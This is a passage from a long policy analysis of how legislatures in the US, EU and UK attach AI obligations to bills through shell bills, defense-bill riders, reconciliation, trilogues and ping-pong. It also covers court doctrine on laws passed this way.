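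The standard example of a replace-everything amendment is the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. In October 2009 the House voted 416–0 for H.R. 3590, a short bill on tax relief for military homebuyers. Senate Majority Leader Harry Reid replaced its text with a health bill of about 2,000 pages, which the Senate passed 60–39 on 24 December. Reid needed a House bill because the health bill contained taxes, and the Constitution requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House. Democrats then lost their sixtieth Senate vote in a special election, so the bill might have failed if the House had changed it. The House accepted the Senate's text by 219–212 in March 2010.

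Two Senate committees had worked in public for months on the bills that Reid combined, so the law did have committee review. Using a shell bill let him settle the combined version in his office without another committee review.

The Senate used the same method in November 2026 to rewrite the rules for environmental permits. Its vehicle was H.R. 2347, a House-passed bill with tax provisions, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026) explains that the negotiators published their first version on 30 September and that a committee approved the text before it went into H.R. 2347. Senators filed more than 170 further amendments but could not agree on which to vote on, so the Senate adopted only the negotiators' own. It passed the bill 62–33 on 19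 November. The House allowed no floor amendments when it voted on 1 December, so its members could only accept or reject the Senate's text.

### How the House sets objections aside

The House has a stricter germaneness rule than many state legislatures, and any member can enforce it by raising a point of order. House rules also require 72 hours between publishing a text and voting on it.

Before debating most major bills, the House adopts a resolution called a special rule. The Rules Committee, where the majority party holds 9 of the 13 seats, drafts it. The special rule sets the length of the debate, lists the amendments that members may offer and can waive points of order. Sometimes it also inserts new text into the bill, so that members who vote for the special rule adopt the text without a separate vote. The House can adopt a special rule by a simple majority, so it can waive its 72-hour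 wait far more easily than California's legislature can.

The House can also suspend its rules, which requires the support of two-thirds of those voting and bars floor amendments. Greenberg Traurig reports that Speaker Mike Johnson considered this for the permitting bill before House leaders chose a special rule.

The Senate has no general rule that amendments must be germane to the bill, so a senator can offer an AI amendment to almost any bill. If 60 senators vote to limit debate, amendments must be germane from then on.

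### How Congress finishes the defense bill

The annual National Defense Authorization Act sets military policy and authorises military spending. The journalist Maggie Eastland notes that it has passed every year for the last half century. That record makes it the best-known must-pass bill and leads legislators to attach provisions that have little to do with the armed forces.

In theory, each chamber passes its own version of the annual defense authorization bill, and a conference committee reconciles the two. In recent years, the leaders of the two armed services committees have usually negotiated a final text in private and put it into an unrelated bill, which both chambers then pass. The fiscal 2026 act became law as S. 1071, which had started as a bill to remove one man's remains from a national cemetery in Texas.

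A formal conference committee may settle only the differences between the House and Senate versions of a bill. Informal negotiators have no such limit, so they can add a provision that neither chamber has passed. If the subject belongs to another committee, they ask that committee's leaders for consent, known as "clearance". One chair's refusal is normally enough to keep the provision out.

### Budget reconciliation and the Byrd rule

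Congress created budget reconciliation for bills that change federal spending, taxes or the debt limit. The Senate may debate such a bill for only 20 hours, after which a simple majority can pass it, so majority parties try to fit as much of their programme as they can into one reconciliation bill.

The Byrd rule, which the Senate adopted in the 1980s at the urging of Senator Robert Byrd, limits what can be attached to a budget reconciliation bill. Any senator can object that a provision is "extraneous" to the budget. The presiding officer rules on the objection with advice from the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official. If the objection is upheld, the provision is dropped unless 60 senators vote to keep it, and the rest of the bill goes ahead.

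Two of the Byrd rule's six tests matter most for AI. A provision is extraneous if it does not change federal spending or revenue, or if the change is "merely incidental" to its non-budgetary effects. The other four tests exclude provisions outside the jurisdiction of the committee that submitted them, provisions that add to the deficit after the years the bill covers, provisions that add to the deficit when their committee has missed its savings target, and changes to Social Security.

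Most frontier AI obligations would fail one of the first two tests.

| Provision | Effect on the federal budget | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publish a safety framework | None | Excluded |
| Developers hire an independent auditor | None, since the developer pays | Excluded |
| Developers report incidents to a federal agency | Small cost of handling the reports | Excluded as incidental |
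| Fines for breaking these duties | Some revenue | Probably excluded as incidental |
| Money for a federal AI safety office | Spending | Could stay |
| A tax on frontier developers | Revenue | Could stay |
| Grants for states that agree not to regulate AI | Spending, with a condition | Could stay |

Fines are the least obvious case. Suppose the budget office expects the fines to raise $30 million over ten years. The provision would pass the first test because it changes federal revenue. It would probably fail the second because its main purpose would clearly be to make companies publish safety frameworks rather than to raise money.

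A drafter might tax frontier developers and exempt those that pass an audit. The tax would raise money, but the parliamentarian could decide that its real purpose was to get developers audited. It is hard to predict how the parliamentarian would rule.

### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into their reconciliation bill. The House Energy and Commerce Committee voted to approve the clause, but it took up only a few lines in a very long bill about taxes and health care, which the House passed 215–214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was in it.

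A flat ban on state AI laws has no clear effect on the federal budget, so the Senate Commerce Committee's chair, Ted Cruz, redrafted it as a condition on spending. States that wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. The parliamentarian allowed a version of this. This approach would be much harder to use on AI developers, because they don't depend on a federal grant programme.

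The ban therefore got past the Byrd rule but failed for political reasons. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first agreed with Cruz on a shorter ban with exceptions, then withdrew her support and proposed deleting the ban. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to delete it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. That margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because the ban had clearly lost by the time of the vote and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

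Reconciliation let Blackburn force all her colleagues to take a public position on one clause, which a senator can rarely do with a finished defense bill. Under reconciliation, senators can still offer amendments and demand a vote on each after the time for debate runs out.

### From the defense bill to online safety

Late in 2025, House leaders tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the fiscal 2026 defense bill, with President Trump's support, but they met resistance in both parties and gave up in early December. On 11 December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the federal broadband money, a condition much like the one the Senate had rejected five months earlier.

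An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, raised this objection within days. The administration still needed Congress, and in March 2026 it published a legislative framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

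Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, reported that by June the administration was offering to accept three online safety measures in return for blocking state AI laws. These were the Kids Online Safety Act, which would make platforms protect minors from certain harms; the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over digital copies of their voice and likeness; and a federal age-verification requirement.

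Sponsors like to attach provisions to the defense bill because Congress feels obliged to pass it by the end of the year. Online safety bills have no such deadline, but they are popular, and members who had campaigned for them would have found it awkward to vote no over a preemption clause. Free speech groups objected to the online safety measures themselves, though, so the package could lose votes over either those measures or the preemption clause.

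By the end of November the trade had not produced a law. The online safety bills themselves still needed a larger bill to carry them, and Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that some senators hoped to use the defense bill.

### Chip exports in the fiscal 2027 defense bill

The House passed its fiscal 2027 defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate's version was still a committee bill in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two. That left Congress a few weeks after the November elections to negotiate a final text.

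Supporters of tighter controls on AI chips used those weeks to add three bills on exports to China. The AI OVERWATCH Act restricts sales of the most advanced chips. The Chip Security Act requires exported chips to have a mechanism for tracking their location or checking inventories. The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips, including those of the Dutch company ASML. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the House-passed defense bill contained nothing comparable, though a proposed Senate amendment included a chip ban.

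On Thursday 3 December, Senator Tim Scott agreed to let all three into the final text, Eastland reported, citing people familiar with the talks. Scott chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls, and he was the last person whose consent the negotiators needed. He agreed shortly before opening a televised hearing at which senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the company's compliance with export rules.

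A chair can clear a bill on a committee's behalf without most of the steps of a formal committee review. If the Banking Committee had taken up the three bills formally, its members could have proposed amendments and voted on them, and outsiders could have read the text first. Scott's staff may have studied the bills carefully, and he may have known that most of his members agreed. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, backed all three. But people outside the talks had only anonymous accounts to tell them that Scott had said yes.

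The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42–2 in January 2026, Kasanmascheff notes. As introduced, the bill required the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain export licences, so that Congress could block a sale by passing a resolution. The version for the defense bill went much further. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them, while Eastland described a ban on sales lasting at least 18 months. The negotiators may have shortened the ban between the two accounts.

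Eastland's sources said the three bills had undergone "minimal changes", which may be true of the last round of talks. But turning a notification procedure into a ban is a large change from the bill as introduced. The 42–2 vote is good evidence that the committee wanted Congress to have more control over chip exports, but weaker evidence that it wanted this particular ban.

Neither Eastland nor Lau and colleagues mention a committee vote on the other two bills, though there may have been one. The negotiators softened the MATCH Act. An earlier version would have stopped companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the new one lets them do so with US permission. Lawmakers had also circulated text from a fourth bill, the BLADE Act, which is not among the three Scott cleared.

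Negotiators can remove a provision in the private stage as easily as they can add one. In 2025 the Senate's defense bill included the GAIN AI Act, which would have given US buyers priority for advanced chips, but the final text left it out after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House. The act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, told Huang at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million to defeat it. A year later, Nvidia was weaker after a scandal in which Huang briefly lost his job, and leaders of both parties in the House wanted chip restrictions in the defense bill.

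The negotiators had not released the final text when Eastland wrote, though her sources expected it within days. Both chambers still had to pass it. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) had warned in November that disputes over total spending and possible military action against Iran made the defense bill's future uncertain.

None of the three measures places safety duties on frontier model developers. But senators have also tried to use the same bill for AI companies. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported one such attempt in September.

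### The FRONTIER Act

The House bill closest to the state laws is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It developed from a draft they published in June that would have blocked state rules for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The sponsors revised it over the next seven weeks. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), co-sponsor Scott Peters credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving the text. The bill has therefore had some outside review, although the sponsors decided how to run that review.

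Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of developer, each of which also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Safety framework, yearly audit, federal registration |
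| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuous assessment by a licensed independent verification organization |

The spending test would cover some companies that the states treat as small. A startup that had spent $1.2 billion and earned $60 million over three years would need a safety framework and an audit under the federal bill. It would not face the main duties under the state laws, because its revenue is far below $500 million a year.

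The bill also defines incidents more broadly. A developer would have to report any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control of the model, even if no one was hurt.

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use if the secretary found that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No state law has anything like this. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. Disobeying an order would carry fines of up to $10 million per violation per day.

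In return, the July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, but all three already exist, so those states could argue that the duties they impose are not "new".

The text has other problems that a committee's lawyers would probably want to fix. The revenue and spending thresholds count a developer's affiliates, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or is under its control, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent company that owns its AI laboratory directly, so the parent's revenue might not count and the laboratory could fall into a lower tier. The bill also refers to its numbered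 definitions by letter, presumably because an earlier draft used letters, but this error is harmless.

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. The bill had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

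On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan published an outline of a revised version. It would replace the ban on state obligations with a federal floor, so that states could keep laws at least as protective as the federal one. The threshold for continuous assessment would fall to $5 billion in AI spending. Developers would choose their own assessors at first, but the Commerce Department would assign them once enough were licensed. This would reduce assessors' incentive to please the developers they assess, a problem that California lawmakers left largely unsolved in SB 813. Obernolte had not signed on, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without him.

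Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November. A federal floor needs careful wording. Suppose the federal law had stricter audits than Illinois but gave companies longer to report incidents. Illinois could keep its 72-hour deadline if courts compared the laws clause by clause, but it might lose both its audit rules and its deadline if they compared the laws as a whole.

### Which route could carry it

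Very little of the FRONTIER Act could pass through reconciliation. Money for the new Commerce Department office might survive the Byrd rule, but the frameworks, audits, incident reports and emergency orders almost certainly would not. The limit on state laws would fail too unless the drafters turned it into a condition on grants, as Cruz did.

The Senate could put the whole act into a bill the House has already passed, because it can replace that bill's text with any text it likes. This would skip the House committee stage, where Trahan's bill has been so far, but the act would still need 60 Senate votes to end debate.

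The defense bill is the most plausible of the fast routes, since negotiators could include every duty in the act and the Byrd rule would not apply. They would want clearance from Energy and Commerce and from Science in the House, and probably from Commerce in the Senate. The preemption clause would be the hard part. The July version offered industry relief from state laws in exchange for federal duties, and the November outline offers much less. Adding either version to the fiscal 2027 bill would also mean enacting emergency powers over private companies before any House committee had voted on those powers.

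Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has openly sought a quick vote on a narrower bill. His AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system, and in November he said Congress could pass it before the session ended. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. It might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill, because the breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. A hearing would be a good place to ask Lieu whether he meant to exclude such cases.

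### What changes in January 2027

Every bill that has not passed expires when the new Congress meets on 3 January. The FRONTIER Act will need a new number and a new referral, and its sponsors will have to collect co-sponsors again. If the chip measures drop out of the defense bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act will lose the benefit of its 42–2 vote. Any House-passed bill that the Senate might have used as a shell will also expire.

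Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The party will control the House Rules Committee, and its committee chairs will decide which provisions to clear. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) predicts that Adam Smith and Jack Reed will lead the two armed services committees, which would make them central to the next defense bill.

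Even with these large majorities, Democrats will still need four Republican senators to end debate on an ordinary bill. If Trump vetoes it, an override takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Reconciliation would let them pass a bill without Republican support in the Senate, but the bill would still have to comply with the Byrd rule, and Trump could still veto it.

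That makes a bill more attractive if the president is reluctant to veto it. The defense bill offers some, but not complete, protection from a veto. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, and Congress overrode him.

Preemption will probably also take a different form. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected caucus chair, has said he would reject a bill that stops states from going further than federal law. He is drafting his own bill on testing and audits, which would set a federal minimum. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 and joins the House in January, also wants federal transparency rules and independently verified safety standards.

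Congress has not settled which committee would examine frontier AI bills. Several committees share responsibility for AI, and Senator John Hickenlooper has proposed a select committee to coordinate the Senate's work. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become Speaker, had not ruled out a House panel. Some incoming chairs have lobbied against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions. If they succeed, a frontier AI bill will still need the consent of several chairs, and each will be able to keep it out of a must-pass bill without a public vote.

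## Adding obligations during negotiations in the European Union and the United Kingdom

European Union legislators settle most of their laws in private negotiations, as US congressional leaders do once a year for the final defense bill. In the United Kingdom, the two chambers negotiate in public by sending amendments back and forth, and a scope rule keeps those amendments within the bill's purpose. Legislators in both systems can add duties on AI developers that were not in the original bill, without relying on shell bills.

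### How a trilogue works

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts almost every proposed law. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the 27 national governments, must then approve an identical text. Each first settles its own position. In Parliament, a committee appoints a rapporteur to lead the work, and the other political groups appoint "shadow" rapporteurs. The committee's report normally becomes Parliament's negotiating mandate. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council then meet with the Commission behind closed doors, in meetings called trilogues.

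The EU treaties don't mention trilogues. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) dates the first ones to 1994. Between 2019 and 2024 the institutions held 973, about three for each law that went through trilogues, and 86% of laws passed at first reading. Members can ask the full Parliament to reject a committee's negotiating mandate. They challenged 20 of 187 mandates in those five years, and all the challenges failed.

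The negotiators work from a table with four columns, one for each institution's position and one for the compromise. Staff settle the technical points and leave the disputed ones to the politicians. Once the negotiators reach a deal, Parliament's committee votes once on the whole text, and then the full Parliament votes. Members may still propose amendments, but if one passes, the negotiators must return to the Council. In practice, members accept or reject the deal as a whole, much as members of the US House do with a text from the Senate.

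Outsiders have some right to see the four-column table, though seeing it after the deal is of little use if they wanted to influence the outcome. In 2018 an EU court ruled that the institutions must give a specific justification for withholding trilogue documents. But Del Monte reports that the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, later found that the Council and the Commission still applied the exceptions to disclosure too broadly.

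### General-purpose models in the AI Act

The AI Act that the Commission proposed in April 2021 regulated AI systems according to their intended use, as the law firm CMS explains. For example, software for ranking job applicants would face strict rules. A model with many uses had no obvious place in this scheme. The Commission's impact assessment, published with the proposal, could not cover duties on general-purpose models because those duties had not been drafted yet.

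The Council added the first such duties in its text of December 2022. Its Article 4b applied the rules for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems that someone might use in a high-risk setting. The Council left the Commission to carry out a consultation and an impact assessment after the law had passed, and then to adapt those rules.

Parliament took a different approach in June 2023, when its Article 28b put duties on the developers of "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build products. Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees had approved the article in May, before the full Parliament voted. It went through more of the usual parliamentary scrutiny than any other version.

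The two texts were hard to combine, and by November some governments opposed binding rules on the models themselves. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reports that Spain, which then chaired the Council, proposed stricter rules for the most capable models, and that France and Germany were among those resisting the plan. The Commission offered a compromise that weakened the rules overall, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*. Negotiators also had little time because European elections were due the following summer.

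On 28 November, Spain sent the governments' ambassadors the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), which was marked for restricted circulation. It contained a merged text that created an upper tier of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The final trilogue began eight days later, on 6 December. Negotiators settled the rules on these models within the first 22 hours, and Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach had largely prevailed over the codes of conduct that France, Germany and Italy wanted.

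| | Draft of 28 November 2023 | AI Act as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation that puts a model in the upper tier, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations |
| 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Also puts a model in the upper tier | One factor when the Commission decides whether to designate a model |
| Duty to evaluate the model | All general-purpose models | Upper tier only, including adversarial testing |
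| Duties to reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Upper tier | Upper tier |

The tenfold cut in the threshold matters most for models just below the frontier. Under the draft, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations and sold to few businesses would have entered the upper tier only if officials had designated it individually. The act places it in that tier by default, although the model falls below the 10^26 threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Parliament's June text had no computing threshold, so no parliamentary committee had voted on either the draft's threshold or the final one before the negotiators made their choice.

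Parliament and the Council have agreed to assess the impact of their own substantial amendments when they consider it appropriate, but neither appears to have done so for this tier. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) includes democratic legitimacy among the questions the act leaves open.

There was plenty of time to read the result before Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024, three months after the deal. In between, the ambassadors considered reopening the negotiations and decided against it, according to the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*. The act also lets the Commission update the threshold, so a badly chosen number is easier to correct than most mistakes in a statute.

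### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would postpone those rules and simplify others. Its main changes would not alter the safety duties on general-purpose models, but they would give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces those duties, more power over products that a developer builds on its own model.

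Parliament and the Council adopted their mandates within two weeks of each other in March 2026 and held the first trilogue on 26 March, the day of Parliament's vote. They reached a deal on 7 May, which Parliament approved on 16 June and the Council adopted on 29 June. According to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

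The omnibus took just over seven months from proposal to final adoption. EU laws agreed at first reading took 13 months on average between July 2019 and December 2022, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *The EU law-making process* (2024). Amending a law is usually quicker than writing one, so the comparison somewhat overstates how rushed the omnibus was. But *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) also describes a "fast-track process" in Parliament, without debate and with few amendments from the floor.

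*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports that the Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, saying its amendments were "technical in nature". The Commission's own guidelines require one when a proposal is likely to have major effects or when there is a choice between policies. It instead published a staff working document and held what Niestadt calls "quite brief" consultations. The Commission's estimate of the savings is hard to reconcile with its claim that the changes were technical. It estimated that the proposal would save companies up to €429.5 million a year, more than half of it from ending their duty to ensure that staff understand AI.

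The European Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared other proposals without impact assessments (*Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules*, 2026). She made the finding in November 2025, six days after the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, and closed the cases in June 2026. One of the proposals was an earlier omnibus on companies' sustainability duties, for which the Commission gave its own departments less than 24 hours over a weekend to comment. The Commission said the shortcuts were justified by urgency, and the Ombudsman objected that it could call almost anything urgent. The finding does not cover the AI omnibus, for which the Commission gave a different justification, so it is only indirect evidence that the Commission skipped a step it should have taken there.

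Outside advice also came late. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the opinions Parliament took into account. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, unions and other groups, gave its opinion on the day Parliament's committees voted, and the Committee of the Regions gave its own on 7 May, the day of the deal.

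### When the omnibus gained a ban on intimate imagery

The omnibus also bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Commission's proposal did not include this ban. Neither did the first draft by Parliament's rapporteurs, Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. Other political groups began to consider a ban early in 2026, when people were using Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to undress women and children in photographs.

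The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* reports that on 11 March the Commission confirmed, in a letter to a member of Parliament, that existing EU law did not prohibit AI systems that make such deepfakes. Parliament's negotiators had included a ban in their compromise text by that day. Agence Europe's *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act* reports that they were following the Council's example. The Council adopted its mandate, which included a ban, on 13 March, and Parliament's two committees approved theirs on 18 March by 101 votes to 9.

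The ban was in both mandates before the first trilogue, and the committees and the full Parliament had voted on it. But it came too late for the Commission's call for evidence, which had closed in October 2025, before the Grok scandal. Nobody had estimated what a ban would cost or which legitimate image tools it might cover.

The negotiators did work on the second problem. A leaked note, the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), shows that they agreed to frame the prohibitions narrowly. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, the final text allows a provider to sell a system that could produce such images if the system has adequate safeguards against producing them. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

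### What the negotiators changed in private

The leaked note contains a better example of a change made during the trilogues themselves. Parliament wanted to take medical devices, toys, lifts, machinery and other regulated products largely out of the AI Act's high-risk rules and deal with them under their own safety laws. The governments refused. In April the Council's presidency, held by Cyprus, presented the ambassadors with four possible concessions, one of which was to make this change for only some of the laws, such as the one on machinery.

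The final deal exempts machinery from the overlapping rules by amending the EU's Machinery Regulation, which did not appear in the title of the Commission's proposal or of either mandate. The change lay between the two sides' positions, so it was a compromise rather than a new subject. But in April, manufacturers had to rely on a leak to find out whether they would be exempt.

| | Upper tier for AI models, 2023 | Ban on intimate imagery, 2026 | Machinery exemption, 2026 |
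|---|---|---|---|
| Committee vote before the trilogues | On duties without a computing threshold | On a ban | On a much broader exemption |
| Impact assessment | None | None | None |
| Time from deal to Parliament's final vote | Three months | 40 days | 40 days |

In all three cases, as with a replace-everything amendment, the early checks applied to a different text from the one that became law. The imagery ban missed the least review because legislators added it before the committees voted. The upper tier missed the most, since negotiators set its central number overnight and Parliament could not have changed it later without reopening the deal.

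Switching a bill's subject from lending to AI, as in Illinois, would still be very difficult in the EU. Normally only the Commission can propose a law, and the EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2015 that the Commission may withdraw a proposal if amendments would defeat its purpose. This is somewhat like a US chair's power to enforce a germaneness rule. Parliament's negotiators must also report to their committee after each trilogue, although Del Monte cites a 2019 study that found some reports missing and others thin.

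### The UK scope rule

In the UK, an amendment must fall within the scope of the bill, which depends mainly on what the bill did when the government introduced it. The long title, a formal description at the top of the bill, is a guide to scope but does not determine it. In the House of Commons, the chair decides whether an amendment is in scope, on the advice of the clerks. The House of Lords has a similar rule on relevance, but its presiding officer can't reject an amendment, so the House relies on members to follow the clerks' advice.

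The rule would stop anyone from replacing the text of a lending bill with an AI law. It also gives ministers an advantage, because they introduce most of the bills that pass and can draft a bill narrowly to keep out unwelcome amendments. A broad bill lets everyone propose a wider range of amendments. For example, the Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 already made it an offence to possess an AI image generator designed to produce child sexual abuse material, so in November 2025 ministers could table amendments to let authorised testers check whether AI models can produce such material.

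### Ping-pong over the Data (Use and Access) Bill

Once the Commons and the Lords have both passed a bill, they must agree on the wording. Each considers the other's amendments and can accept them, reject them or propose an alternative. Politicians call this exchange "ping-pong". If both sides insist on their positions and neither offers an alternative, the bill dies. The Parliament Acts let the Commons eventually override the Lords, but only on bills that started in the Commons.

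The longest recent exchange between the Lords and the Commons over AI concerned the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which the government introduced in the Lords in October 2024. In January 2025 the Lords added clauses proposed by Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, to make AI developers disclose which copyrighted works they had used in training. The Commons removed them. In May and June the Lords sent back several versions of the disclosure duty, and the Commons rejected each one.

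The Commons once rejected Kidron's amendment on the grounds that it would cost public money. By convention the Lords do not insist on an amendment after that, so she had to redraft it. Because the bill had started in the Lords, the Parliament Acts did not apply and peers could have blocked it. They gave way instead, and the bill became law on 19 June 2025 without the disclosure duty. Ministers had agreed only to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on AI and copyright within nine months.

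The versions exchanged during ping-pong went to the floor of each chamber without a committee stage. The last amendments to Illinois's SB 315 also skipped committee, but Kidron's amendments were short, both chambers debated them in public, and by June every member who had followed the bill knew the argument.

### Frontier models in UK bills

Kidron's clauses would have covered frontier developers, among many others, but they concerned copyright rather than catastrophic risk. The testing amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill would permit testing but would not oblige developers to do anything. Neither resembles the safety frameworks, audits and incident reports in the US state laws.

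The UK government promised in July 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill to do so by the time the data bill passed. Until there is one, a legislator who wants frontier AI obligations has to find a bill whose scope already covers them. Few might fit within the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced in November 2025 to protect essential services and data centres. A duty to protect model weights from theft would arguably be in scope, but a yearly audit of catastrophic risk probably would not.

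UK ministers do not need to use another bill to legislate quickly, because no constitutional rule requires Parliament to wait between stages. On Saturday 12 April 2025, both chambers passed an emergency bill on the steel industry in a single day. A frontier AI bill could in principle pass as quickly under its own title, with as little scrutiny as any gut-and-amend bill.

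## Whether courts strike down laws passed this way

A company that objects to how legislators passed a frontier AI law can ask a court to declare it void. Its chances depend mainly on where it sues. Federal and Illinois judges accept the presiding officers' word that a bill passed properly. Judges in Kentucky, Pennsylvania and Hawaii check for themselves, and since 2018 the supreme court of each of those states has struck down a law that legislators had passed by removing a bill's original text and inserting new text.

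### The enrolled-bill doctrine

After both chambers pass a bill, clerks prepare a final copy, called the enrolled bill, and the presiding officers sign it. Under the enrolled-bill doctrine, judges treat the signed copy as conclusive proof that the legislature passed the bill as the constitution requires. They won't look at journals or earlier drafts that suggest otherwise.

The leading federal case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Field v. Clark* (1892). Marshall Field & Co. and two other importers wanted refunds of the duties they had paid under the tariff act of October 1890, which they argued had never become law. According to the records of Congress, both chambers had passed a section refunding part of the tobacco tax, but the copy that the presiding officers and the president signed did not contain it.

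The justices agreed with the importers that a bill Congress had not passed could not be a law, but disagreed about how anyone could prove that Congress had not passed it. They held that once the presiding officers had signed the bill in open session and the president had approved it, its authentication was "complete and unimpeachable".

One reason was respect for the other branches of government. The signatures are a formal assurance from Congress and the president, and a judge who looks for evidence beyond them questions that assurance. The importers objected that two presiding officers could then impose a law that Congress had never passed. The justices thought this too remote to take seriously, because it would require a conspiracy that included clerks and committee members. But the importers had alleged only that someone left a section out of the final copy, which could happen by accident.

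The other reason was certainty, since people pay taxes and do business assuming that published laws are valid. The justices quoted a New Jersey judge who thought clerks compiled legislative journals from "loose and hasty memoranda", and feared that anyone with access to a journal could invalidate a law by altering a few lines. They also quoted a California judge who would rather let a provision become law by mistake, or even by fraud, than leave every act open to challenge.

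The worry about unreliable journals barely applies to a law like SB 315, because the legislature published each amendment and the date of each vote. The other part of the argument is stronger today, because if a legislature has used shell bills for decades, a ruling against one law casts doubt on many others, even when the records are good.

*Field* concerned an act of Congress, but state courts choose their own rule. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that Texas judges relied on the signed copy, while those in Tennessee, Virginia and Wisconsin let the journals override it. In *Young v. Galloway* (1945), the Oregon Supreme Court mentioned a stricter approach, in which a bill counts as law only if the journals show that it met the constitution's requirements at every stage.

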